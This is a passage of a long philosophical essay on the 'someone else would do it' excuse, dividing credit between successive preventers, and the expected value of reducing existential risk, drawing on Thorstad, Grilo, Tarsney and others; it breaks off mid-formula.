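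A consequentialist can answer that the people whom the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. If his half-hearted research would delay a weapon for a year, they might ask why his integrity should count for more than their lives. This answer is strong if the replacement would do far more harm than George, but weaker if both would do the same work, because George's refusal would then leave only his family worse off. Integrity may still give him a good reason to refuse in that case, but his refusal wouldn't prevent any harm.

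Many people would instead ask George what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that this question, asked properly, has the same answer as asking what would happen if George alone accepted. A proper description of George's act must include everything that affects its consequences. So we should ask what would happen if every chemist accepted a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and it would make no difference. Leaving out what others will do would avoid this result, but it can be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone because it would be best if everyone disarmed, and then be destroyed.

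Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. George and the other chemist could prevent the research if both refused, although neither could prevent it alone. A consequentialist can accept this and still say that George controls only one of the two decisions. If George knows the other chemist will accept, refusing alone does no good, and he would do better to try to persuade the other chemist to refuse too.

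Recent work on such collective reasons includes *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024), a collection of nine papers from one research project. In one, Anne Schwenkenbecher distinguishes asking "what should I do, given what others do?" from asking "what should we do?" and then working out one's own part. In another, Mark Budolfson challenges the claim by Parfit and others that morality can never be directly self-defeating when everyone follows it.

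In a 2015 paper, Felix Pinkert tries to solve the problem within consequentialism. When two plants each discharge enough to make the same people ill, neither firm does wrong according to ordinary act-consequentialism, because closing one plant alone helps nobody. Pinkert adds the requirement that each firm be ready to close if the other would close too. A firm that would keep polluting regardless fails this test, even though its closure would achieve nothing now. By the same test, George could take the job without fault if he would have joined a general refusal. People who use "someone else would do it" as a cover for not caring fail the test. A strict act-consequentialist may reply that this requirement is a test of the agent's character and doesn't change whether the act is wrong.

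Nefsky rejects the assumption that helping to bring about an outcome requires making a difference to it. On her account, roughly, an act can help if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A person who gives a pint of water can therefore help to relieve the thirsty men even if nobody would notice its absence, as long as too few people might give. The account also gives George a reason to refuse if it is uncertain whether enough chemists will refuse for the post to stay empty. It seems to give him none if somebody is certain to accept, because his refusal then can't help to stop the research. Her account therefore supports giving the water more clearly than it supports George's refusal. A consequentialist may add that refusing has some expected value anyway when the outcome is uncertain, though Nefsky would deny this for effects as small as a drop.

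Fairness offers a different kind of reason to refuse. Glover distinguishes someone who stops helping to push a car, which leaves the others with more work, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) object that people who care about fairness think failing to do one's part is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. If these people are right, a chemist who takes a weapons job while his colleagues refuse such work on principle treats them unfairly, even if the research proceeds at the same pace. Consequentialists who value fairness could count this unfairness as a bad outcome in itself, but they would then have to say how much weapons research is worth tolerating to avoid it.

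### Dividing the credit between successive preventers

The excuse has a counterpart for good acts, since someone who prevents a harm may wonder how much credit belongs to those who later keep it from returning. Suppose the owner closes his plant, and five years later a rival applies to build another. An official refuses the permit, and the river stays clean for the full fifty years. The rival would never have applied if the owner had kept his plant open.

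Without the owner's closure, 50,000 people would have fallen ill, because the old plant would have kept running and the official would have had nothing to refuse. Without the official's refusal, the rival's plant would have made 45,000 people ill. Their counterfactual impacts add up to 95,000 illnesses prevented, although there were only 50,000 to prevent. Preventing the 45,000 illnesses after year five took both decisions, so adding the two impacts counts them twice.

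Several acts can each be necessary to prevent a single harm. If someone pulls a child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and keeps her breathing until it arrives, all three acts may have been necessary to save her, but together they saved only one life. What would have happened without one of the acts is a different question from what would have happened without any of them.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting by averaging what each person adds over the two orders in which they could have acted. If the owner comes first, he adds 5,000, for the five clean years before the rival builds, and the official then adds 45,000. If the official comes first, she adds nothing, because the old plant is still running, and the owner then adds all 50,000. The owner's average is 27,500 and the official's is 22,500, which add up to the correct total of 50,000.

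Now suppose that protecting the river also requires a second official to refuse another application in year twenty. If either official fails to refuse, a plant opens at that point and runs until year fifty.

| Illnesses prevented | Impact, one official | Shapley value, one official | Impact, two officials | Shapley value, two officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 50,000 | 27,500 | 50,000 | 22,500 |
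| First official | 45,000 | 22,500 | 45,000 | 17,500 |
| Second official | – | – | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 |

The owner's Shapley value falls when protecting the river requires one more person, even though closing the plant is just as necessary as before. Those who act earlier get a larger share of the credit, because later refusals achieve nothing unless the earlier ones have succeeded.

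As with the owner and his bank, these shares can mislead someone who uses them to decide what to do. Suppose the owner has already closed, and the only official has time either to fight the rival's application or to prevent 30,000 illnesses on another river. Fighting the application would prevent 45,000 illnesses, so she should do that. If she instead compared her Shapley value of 22,500 with the 30,000, she would go to the other river, and 15,000 more people would fall ill.

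### Wanting to be the one who prevents it

A person who cared only about the river wouldn't mind who got the credit. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that wanting to make a difference can conflict with benevolence, which they describe as wanting the world to be better. In their simplest example, Abdullah and Jacinta see a child drowning, and only one of them can attempt the rescue. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. The child gains nothing from this and may be in greater danger.

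Jacinta can correct her mistake by comparing outcomes instead of asking who caused them, since she makes a better difference by standing aside. But this approach has problems too. Jon hears of a landslide in the next town and can join the rescue. If it is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Anyone who wants to make the biggest possible difference would hope for the severe landslide. The authors think this hope is contrary to benevolence, but note that it needn't lead Jon to act badly, since he can't choose how severe the landslide is and should help in either case.

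The conflict affects choices when people want to be sure that they personally make a difference. Suppose that if someone does nothing, a coin toss will give the world 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails. She could add 10 units either way, for a result of 20 or 10. Or she could add nothing on heads and 21 on tails, for a result of 10 or 21. The gamble gives the world a slightly better prospect, because it keeps the same chance of 10 and replaces the chance of 20 with an equal chance of 21. But it carries a 50% chance that she achieves nothing, so someone who strongly dislikes that risk will choose the sure contribution. For the same reason, an owner who can't bear the thought of a rival undoing his work might prefer a few guaranteed years of clean water to a gamble with a better prospect for the river.

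When several people reason like this, they can all end up with less of what they want. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both men choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Two risky projects therefore save four lives for certain, while two safe ones save as many but also do some harm. Rio and Renzo both choose the safe projects, because each wants to be sure that he himself has saved somebody.

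The authors don't object to maximising the expected difference one makes, and they don't claim that every other wish to make a difference is wrong. They suggest that such a wish may often be a wish for a more meaningful life. This criticism hardly applies to Williams, since he never claimed that George refused out of benevolence. It applies to anyone who refuses a job mainly to have prevented something, when a replacement would do more harm than they would.

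### How people judge those whom others could replace

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested whether people think someone is less responsible for an outcome if others could have taken their place. In their first experiment, fifty participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. The number of other villagers who could have done each job ranged from zero to three. Participants rated how responsible each builder was for the ship, from 0 to 100. Another fifty rated gears in a machine that had spare parts.

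Builders with more possible replacements received lower responsibility ratings, although every builder had contributed equally. Each additional replacement lowered the rating by less than the one before. The researchers explained this with a model based on the chance that at least one replacement would have been available, which is the calculation used above for the three chemists. In the model they fitted to the ratings of people, a builder whom nobody could replace scored about 88, and one whom somebody would certainly have replaced scored about 60, so replaceability reduced responsibility by roughly a third. But the ratings of 18 of the 50 participants fitted better with a model in which only the actual contribution counts.

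In the second experiment, with 100 new participants, the potential replacements were either busy or free. Builders with four free replacements received an average responsibility rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for those with four busy ones. A third experiment, with 100 students, again found lower ratings for builders who were easier to replace. In all three experiments, participants judged responsibility for successfully building a ship or a machine, not whether anyone had acted wrongly. The researchers expect people to excuse harm in the same way, but these experiments didn't test that.

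Other experiments have tested this argument with real harm. As Wu and Gerstenberg report, Armin Falk and Nora Szech found in 2013 that more people were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum when they decided through a market trade than when they decided alone. Traders could tell themselves that if they didn't make the deal, someone else would. But markets differ from private decisions in other ways, such as letting people bargain and see what others do.

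In a 2020 study, Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech isolated the effect of being replaceable. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member chose the money. A significantly larger share chose the money in the groups. The researchers found that a main reason was people's beliefs about whether their own choice would be decisive.

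Those beliefs may have been reasonable. If each of the other seven has a 50% chance of taking the money, there is only a 1 in 128 chance that they all refuse. Taking the money then kills one-sixteenth of a mouse in expectation, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. But if each of the others has only a 10% chance of taking the money, they all refuse 48% of the time, and the expected harm rises to 3.8 mice.

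## Preventing extinction now when later centuries carry the same risk

Humanity faces more kinds of threat than the owner of the plant, who has only one kind of rival to worry about. If humanity survives this century, it will face some of the same dangers in the next, along with others that nobody has thought of yet. Any of them could cause the extinction that was prevented earlier. In the terms used for the river, these later causes depend on the first success, since nobody can wipe out a species that is already extinct. Preventing extinction now might therefore be worth only the time humanity gains before the next catastrophe.

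Many philosophers believe that preventing extinction now is very valuable because it protects everything humanity might do over millions of years. Many of them also believe the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these two beliefs conflict, because a high level of risk usually weakens the case for reducing it.

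### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that Harris, in *Summary*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity gets that value only if it survives the century. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

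v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, for a total of v/r. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv.

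The gain from halving this century's risk doesn't depend on r. If r is 20%, halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.5v, or half a century's value. If r is 2%, it adds only one point to the chance of a future worth 50v, which is the same gain.

If f is 1, the project would remove this century's risk completely and guarantee that humanity survives the century. Afterwards, people would face a risk of r in every century to come, as they do now. The project would therefore delay the danger by a hundred years, and that delay is worth v, all of it interim gain.

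One century is still worth a great deal. If ten billion people live through it, v is a trillion life-years, and cutting this century's risk by 1% of its present level is worth ten billion life-years. But cutting the risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth only one life-year. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

### Changing the assumptions

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so we could compare reductions of the same absolute size instead. If f now stands for the amount subtracted from r, the project is worth fv/r. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. This makes it harder to argue that both the risk and the value of reducing it are high.

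Later centuries might also be better than this one, because more people live in them or live better. If value grows linearly, the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. A guaranteed century then adds v immediately and makes every later century humanity reaches worth v more. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to reach four later centuries, so the guarantee is worth 5v instead of v. Faster growth raises the figure further. Thorstad considers quadratic growth and also cubic growth, which might occur if people spread through space at a constant speed in all directions.

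| Value of later centuries | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. Growth can make the cut enormously valuable, but mainly when the risk is already low. At a risk of 20% per century, even cubic growth gives the cut only about 60 centuries' worth of value.

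This would change if the value of each century grew exponentially. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, the value of the future becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the one before, which requires growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that no such growth can continue forever. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

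Eliminating the risk for the next ten centuries, rather than only the present one, would be worth 10v, which is still modest if the danger then returns. A project that cut the risk by a fraction f in every century would produce a lasting gain of fv/((1 − f)r). If the risk r is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18% and raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45v, but Thorstad doubts that anything we do today could lower the risk in the very distant future.

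### The time of perils

An astronomical value returns if the risk is about to fall for other reasons. The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Let the risk be r for N centuries and a much lower s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

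fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is an interim gain and never exceeds fv. The second is a lasting gain. The project raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, and if humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, it reaches a safe future worth v(1 − s)/s.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points and the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 points. The safe future is worth 9,999v, so the cut is worth about 160v, or 1,600 times as much as in the Simple Model. Thorstad's results for other cases are below.

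| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Preventing extinction now is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad gives the example of someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. She should do a lot to survive, because a long life probably follows. If she faced the same risk every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might as well enjoy the time she had.

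The later risk also has to be very low. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. The bottom row therefore describes a future in which humanity has removed nearly all the risk it creates itself.

Thorstad sees little reason to expect this. People who believe the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage them, for example by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make safety at most twenty times as important to their governments as it is now. Even if the risk fell in the same proportion, it would go from 20% to 1%, which is only the top row of the table. Voters would also probably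 reject a government much more patient than they were.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but asteroids are a small part of the total risk. It would do less against an engineered disease, which could travel between planets with the people it infects. The distances between star systems might give people time to prepare, but only many millennia from now. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

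### Uncertainty about the rate

At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about one in 10^969. Nobody has evidence that could justify so much confidence in extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That rate gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which the reply accepts as plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

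One problem is that some dangers don't recur. An asteroid could strike in any century, but humanity may face the danger of superintelligent AI only once. Such AI may also prove impossible to build. Given these possibilities, the reply suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

Modest probabilities like these matter a great deal because we have to average the results, not the rates of risk, as with the uncertain market for the owner's chemical. If someone gives a 5% probability to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 5% of 160v plus 95% of 0.1v, or about 8.1v. That is 81 times the Simple Model's figure, even though she thinks that model is 95% likely to be right.

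The size of the increase depends on which kind of safety she assigns the 5% to. If she expects ten dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth only about 0.24v. So a general feeling that humanity has a decent chance doesn't settle how valuable the cut is.

Danger might also return after a long period of safety. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a future with several dangerous periods, which it calls great filters. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries and a hundred safe ones, humanity faces five more centuries with a 20% risk of extinction in each. It has about a one in three chance of surviving them, so the 160v falls to about 54v. Each additional filter like this would reduce the value of the future after it by about another two-thirds.

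Muñoz Morán examines 20 combinations of risk and growth and finds that reducing risk has finite value in all of them. He takes this to mean that no scenario with a minuscule probability will outweigh all the others. But a finite value can be large enough to dominate the average, as 160v does here. His proof also doesn't cover a risk that falls exponentially towards zero.

Estimates of the present risk are disputed. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that the Stern Review's rate is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at the Stern Review's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of it. Someone who finds these two rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure. Removing a fixed amount of risk is more valuable when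 the rate is lower, so people who want to show that such projects matter have a reason to argue that humanity is fairly safe.

### Whether growth will make humanity safer

In objecting to the time of perils hypothesis, Thorstad replies to an economic argument that he considers among the best for it. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country grows, then falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about buying more things. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk would follow the same pattern.

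Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, present a new model that they believe withstands the criticism. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate, and makes more consumption possible but also more danger. Society consumes a fraction x of what it could and gives up the rest for the sake of safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is:

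δ = kA^α x^β

Here k, α and β are constants. A larger α makes technology more dangerous, and a larger β makes sacrifices more effective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could lower its risk by keeping consumption fixed and using all further growth for safety.

A planner chooses x to make people as well off as possible, giving less weight to the future. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up none of it and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

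Whether this is enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is greater than 1, the risk falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have some chance of never causing its own extinction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case in which γ is 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics. The present risk is 0.1% a year. It rises for about 25 more years and then falls, eventually by only 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. The risk keeps falling after its peak in this simulation, whereas Thorstad's table holds it at 20% throughout the dangerous period, which makes a long one look hopeless. Adding one percentage point to the chance of surviving the next few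 decades would add at least 0.65 points to the chance of lasting survival, so most of the benefit would be permanent.

In this model, halting technology would make a catastrophe inevitable, because a constant risk will eventually produce one. This assumes that the danger comes from existing technologies. If it comes from discovering new ones, halting is the safest course, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of faster progress is ambiguous.

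The complaint about consumption doesn't apply to the new model, because technology drives the risk. The planner doesn't need to be unusually patient either. But the model still assumes that policy is optimal, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may be far from it. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α. They defend this assumption by saying that humanity could otherwise avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would destroy civilization anyway. That gives us good reason to hope that β is larger without showing that it is.

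### Cumulative and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to other writers' published estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

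Thorstad objects that the risk in this calculation is cumulative, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. Lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point requires humanity to have at least that much chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If every century carries the same risk, the risk per century can't be higher than about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many people estimate for this century. On this view, even this small reduction requires almost every later generation to cooperate. If one generation runs a one in ten risk when the target is one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to eliminate their risk to make up for it.

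The objection is strong if the risk is constant, but someone who accepts a 5% chance of a time of perils can largely avoid it. If there is a 5% chance that surviving this century leads to a billion safe years, cutting this century's risk by two in ten million raises the chance of getting those years by one in a hundred million. This is Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, and it requires no extra effort from later generations.

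Thorstad's other criticism concerns background risk, the danger from causes that a project doesn't address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would cut the biological risk by 1% of its level, and that a catastrophe would deprive humanity of a million years with a population of ten billion. But if the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only five more centuries after escaping a biological catastrophe, instead of 10,000. Each year of life saved then costs 2,000 times as much.

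Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk. A 1% cut in b for this century adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r life-years. If the cut applies in every century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)). The table shows the cost per life-year for the three ranges of b that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, with two errors in Thorstad's arithmetic corrected.

| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | Cut in every century, r = 20% | Cut in this century only, r = 20% | Cut in this century only, r = 1% |
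|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

(In the last column, the top row stops at b = 0.01, since the biological risk can't exceed the total.)

Thorstad compares these figures with the best global health charities, which he estimates can save a year of life for about $100. If the total risk is 20% and the spending helps only this century, it costs more than that per year of life saved in every row. If the risk is 1%, it costs less only in the first row. The choice of biological risk estimate affects the result even more than his correction does, since the highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest.

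The same benchmark can also make reducing risk look very worthwhile. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's total risk by 1% of its level is worth ten billion life-years. At $100 per life-year, that would justify spending up to a trillion dollars, even if the risk in later centuries never falls.

Thorstad's third criticism is that writers often assume the population will stay near the highest number that Earth or space could support. Most demographers expect it to start falling around the end of this century. In a projection he cites by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, women eventually have 1.66 children on average, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. This would reduce the lasting gain too, because a permanently safe future would then contain only about as many lives as two or three centuries at ten billion lives each.

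### How likely lasting safety has to be

Both sides can accept the arithmetic of the Simple Model. They disagree about how likely humanity is to become very safe within a few centuries. If the chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of only 0.01% is above about one in 1,600, the expected lasting gain from a 10% cut is larger than the Simple Model's whole value. Thorstad argues that the case for a time of perils is inconclusive, but an inconclusive case alone doesn't make the probability that low.

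His doubts are stronger against less favourable versions. With ten dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the probability would have to exceed about one in 27. His opponents therefore need to argue that the dangerous period will be short, that the risk afterwards will be very low, and that a large population will last for thousands of centuries. They also need to accept that a small probability of an enormous gain can outweigh a smaller but much more certain gain. Many people are wary of that when the probability is one in a million, but a probability of one in twenty is harder to object to.

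## How long the difference made by prevention lasts

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Many people think he may have prevented a nuclear war. In an online discussion of Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Vasco Grilo wrote that he found it very implausible that anything done today could meaningfully change expected welfare more than a few centuries from now, and he applied this to Petrov's decision too.

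Another participant replied that this could be true of Petrov only if the effects of the war would have faded within a few centuries, or if a similar war was bound to happen in that time anyway. Any prevention can stop making a difference for the same reasons, because the world might have recovered from the harm or may still suffer it later.

### Whether the world would have recovered

Grilo's argument relied mainly on the world recovering from large losses of life. He estimated that if anyone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, 9.7 million people will die on average, or about 0.12% of the world's population. About as many died of cancer in 2021, and he doubted that a year without cancer deaths would meaningfully improve the world a thousand years later. He also asked whether the world will be meaningfully worse in 300 years because of the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's population.

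His average is a poor guide to Petrov's case because it includes wars in which someone uses only one or two weapons. The Black Death is a closer comparison, and Europe's population eventually recovered from it. Whether a modern population would recover too depends on how people decide how many children to have. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares three models of that decision.

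In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half of all people die, the survivors have twice as much land each, so they can support larger families, and the population grows back to its old limit. In a model where social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population may still grow, but it stays at half of what it would have been.

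In the third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, workers are scarce after the disaster, so wages rise. Parents can then afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. With standard parameter values, the population partly recovers if fewer than about 13% of people die. If more die, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the original one.

This assumes that the disaster leaves farms and factories intact, which a nuclear war would not. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages don't change and people have no economic reason to have more children. Economic models without a fixed limit on resources then imply that the loss of half the population is permanent.

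Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing extinction may not be uniquely valuable. They assume that governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each disaster saves the same number of present lives. A donor who counts all future lives equally should then look for disasters with a high ratio of long-run to immediate percentage loss. This ratio is 1 for extinction and for a war that permanently halves the population. In the Barro-Becker calculation, it exceeds 1 for many smaller disasters and peaks at a death toll of about 35%, though Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing firm conclusions from this.

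If fertility follows the Barro-Becker model for ever, a donor could permanently raise the population by one part in eight billion by saving one person's life and giving that person an average share of the world's capital. Saving the life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and the capital costs another $40,000. With 10^24 future lives expected, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives, compared with an earlier estimate of 200 million for $100 spent on biosecurity.

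That figure is hard to believe, and Alexandrie and Eden say that no one should take it literally. A future with 10^24 people would probably run into resource limits at some point, and in the Malthusian model the extra people would make no difference after that. But even a one in 1,000 chance that the Barro-Becker model holds forever would make the bed nets and capital slightly better than biosecurity. I conclude only that we can't assume recovery from a large war or rule it out.

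### Whether another war was bound to come

Grilo puts the chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war at 1.31% a year. At that rate, the chance of 300 years without a detonation is about 2%. But the relevant return rate for Petrov is that of wars as large as the one he may have prevented. If that rate is 0.2% a year, the chance of no such war in 300 years is 55%.

Much of the difference made by preventing a war may last even if a later war is certain. Suppose each large war permanently halves the population, and a later one will happen whatever Petrov does. With both wars, the population is a quarter of what it would have been with neither, and with only the later one it is half. Petrov's decision therefore doubles the population that remains after the later war. As with the owner's rival, the later war cancels this gain only if it would not have happened had he failed, for example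 because a war in 1983 would have destroyed the arsenals or frightened the survivors into disarming.

Grilo's critic then replaced the nuclear war with an engineered disease that kills everyone, which rules out recovery unless another intelligent species appears. Let U be the expected welfare in some year five centuries from now. An act with a probability p of causing immediate extinction reduces this to (1 − p)U, so the expected loss is pU. The loss is negligible only if p or U is. Grilo answered that p is negligible. He thinks any conceivable project changes the risk of extinction by an astronomically small amount for its cost, and he guesses that the risk over the next ten years is about one in ten million. These low estimates are a reason to think extinction is hard to cause or prevent, but they don't show that the effects of preventing it would fade.

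### Postponing extinction by a year

Grilo makes another argument in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* He agrees that the future has astronomical expected value but objects to multiplying that value by the reduction in extinction risk, because the reduction may not make the most valuable futures any more likely. It may only move probability to futures slightly better than extinction, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He thinks the easiest way to avoid extinction in one year is to postpone it to the next.

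Grilo illustrates this with 101 possible futures. Future 0 is extinction this year and is worth nothing, future 1 is worth 9, future 2 is worth 99, and so on up to future 100, which is worth about 10^100. If a project removes a 1% chance of future 0, and all of that probability goes to future 1, the project is worth only 0.09. He compares the probability removed from future 0 to a pen that disappears from his desk while he is out of the room for ten minutes. The pen could in principle be millions of kilometres away, but it is probably still in the house.

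His critic replied that the chance of reaching the distant future is the product of the chances of surviving each year. Raising this year's chance therefore raises the product in proportion, unless the chances for later years fall. If U now stands for the expected value of the future given that humanity survives this year, lowering this year's risk by q is worth qU. For Grilo to be right, preventing extinction in 2025 would have to make it more likely in 2026, and the critic saw no reason to expect that. Grilo answered that he didn't expect people to get worse at preventing extinction, but thought it was far easier to move probability to a nearby future than to a distant one.

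The formula qU rests on an unstated assumption that the worlds the project saves are like the average surviving world. But a world that needed saving contained a serious danger, which may still be there the following year. Suppose the project lowers this year's risk by one percentage point, and an average surviving world lasts another million years. By the formula, the project is worth 10,000 years. If every saved world ends a year later, the project is worth 0.01 years. If one saved world in 1,000 escapes the danger permanently and the others end a year later, the project is worth about ten years.

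The disagreement is about how often prevention removes a danger rather than postpones it, which depends on the danger. A deflected asteroid may never come back. Once Petrov had correctly identified a false alarm, that alarm was over, but the missiles and the faulty warning system remained. Similarly, a regime persuaded not to use a doomsday weapon still has the weapon and could use it later.

Grilo's general claim seems too strong to hold for all of these. In one illustration, the extra probability that a project gives to a future falls exponentially with the number of lives in that future. The gain would then be about 10^43 times smaller for a future with 100 more lives, which would be very implausible for a project that deflects an asteroid.

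The critic also doubts that reducing near-term extinction risk is astronomically valuable, but for a reason close to Thorstad's. Unless this is a time of perils, in which risk is high now but will later fall sharply, the future can be that valuable only if extinction risk is already so low that there is little to reduce. Grilo still believes that the future is astronomically valuable and that no project is astronomically cost-effective.

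### A rate at which effects are cancelled

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, includes both recovery and recurrence in one calculation. A project tries to put the world into a good state, such as one with an intelligent civilization. Later events can make it no longer matter whether the project succeeded. A catastrophe may destroy the civilization that the project saved, or, if the project failed and humanity died out, another species may evolve or arrive from space and build a new civilization.

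Let r be the yearly rate of such events. Let p be the amount by which the project raises the chance of the good state, v the yearly value of being in that state, and T the last year that counts. If civilization stays on Earth at a constant size, the project is worth:

pv ∫ e^(−rt) dt = pv(1 − e^(−rT))/r, with the integral running from 0 to T

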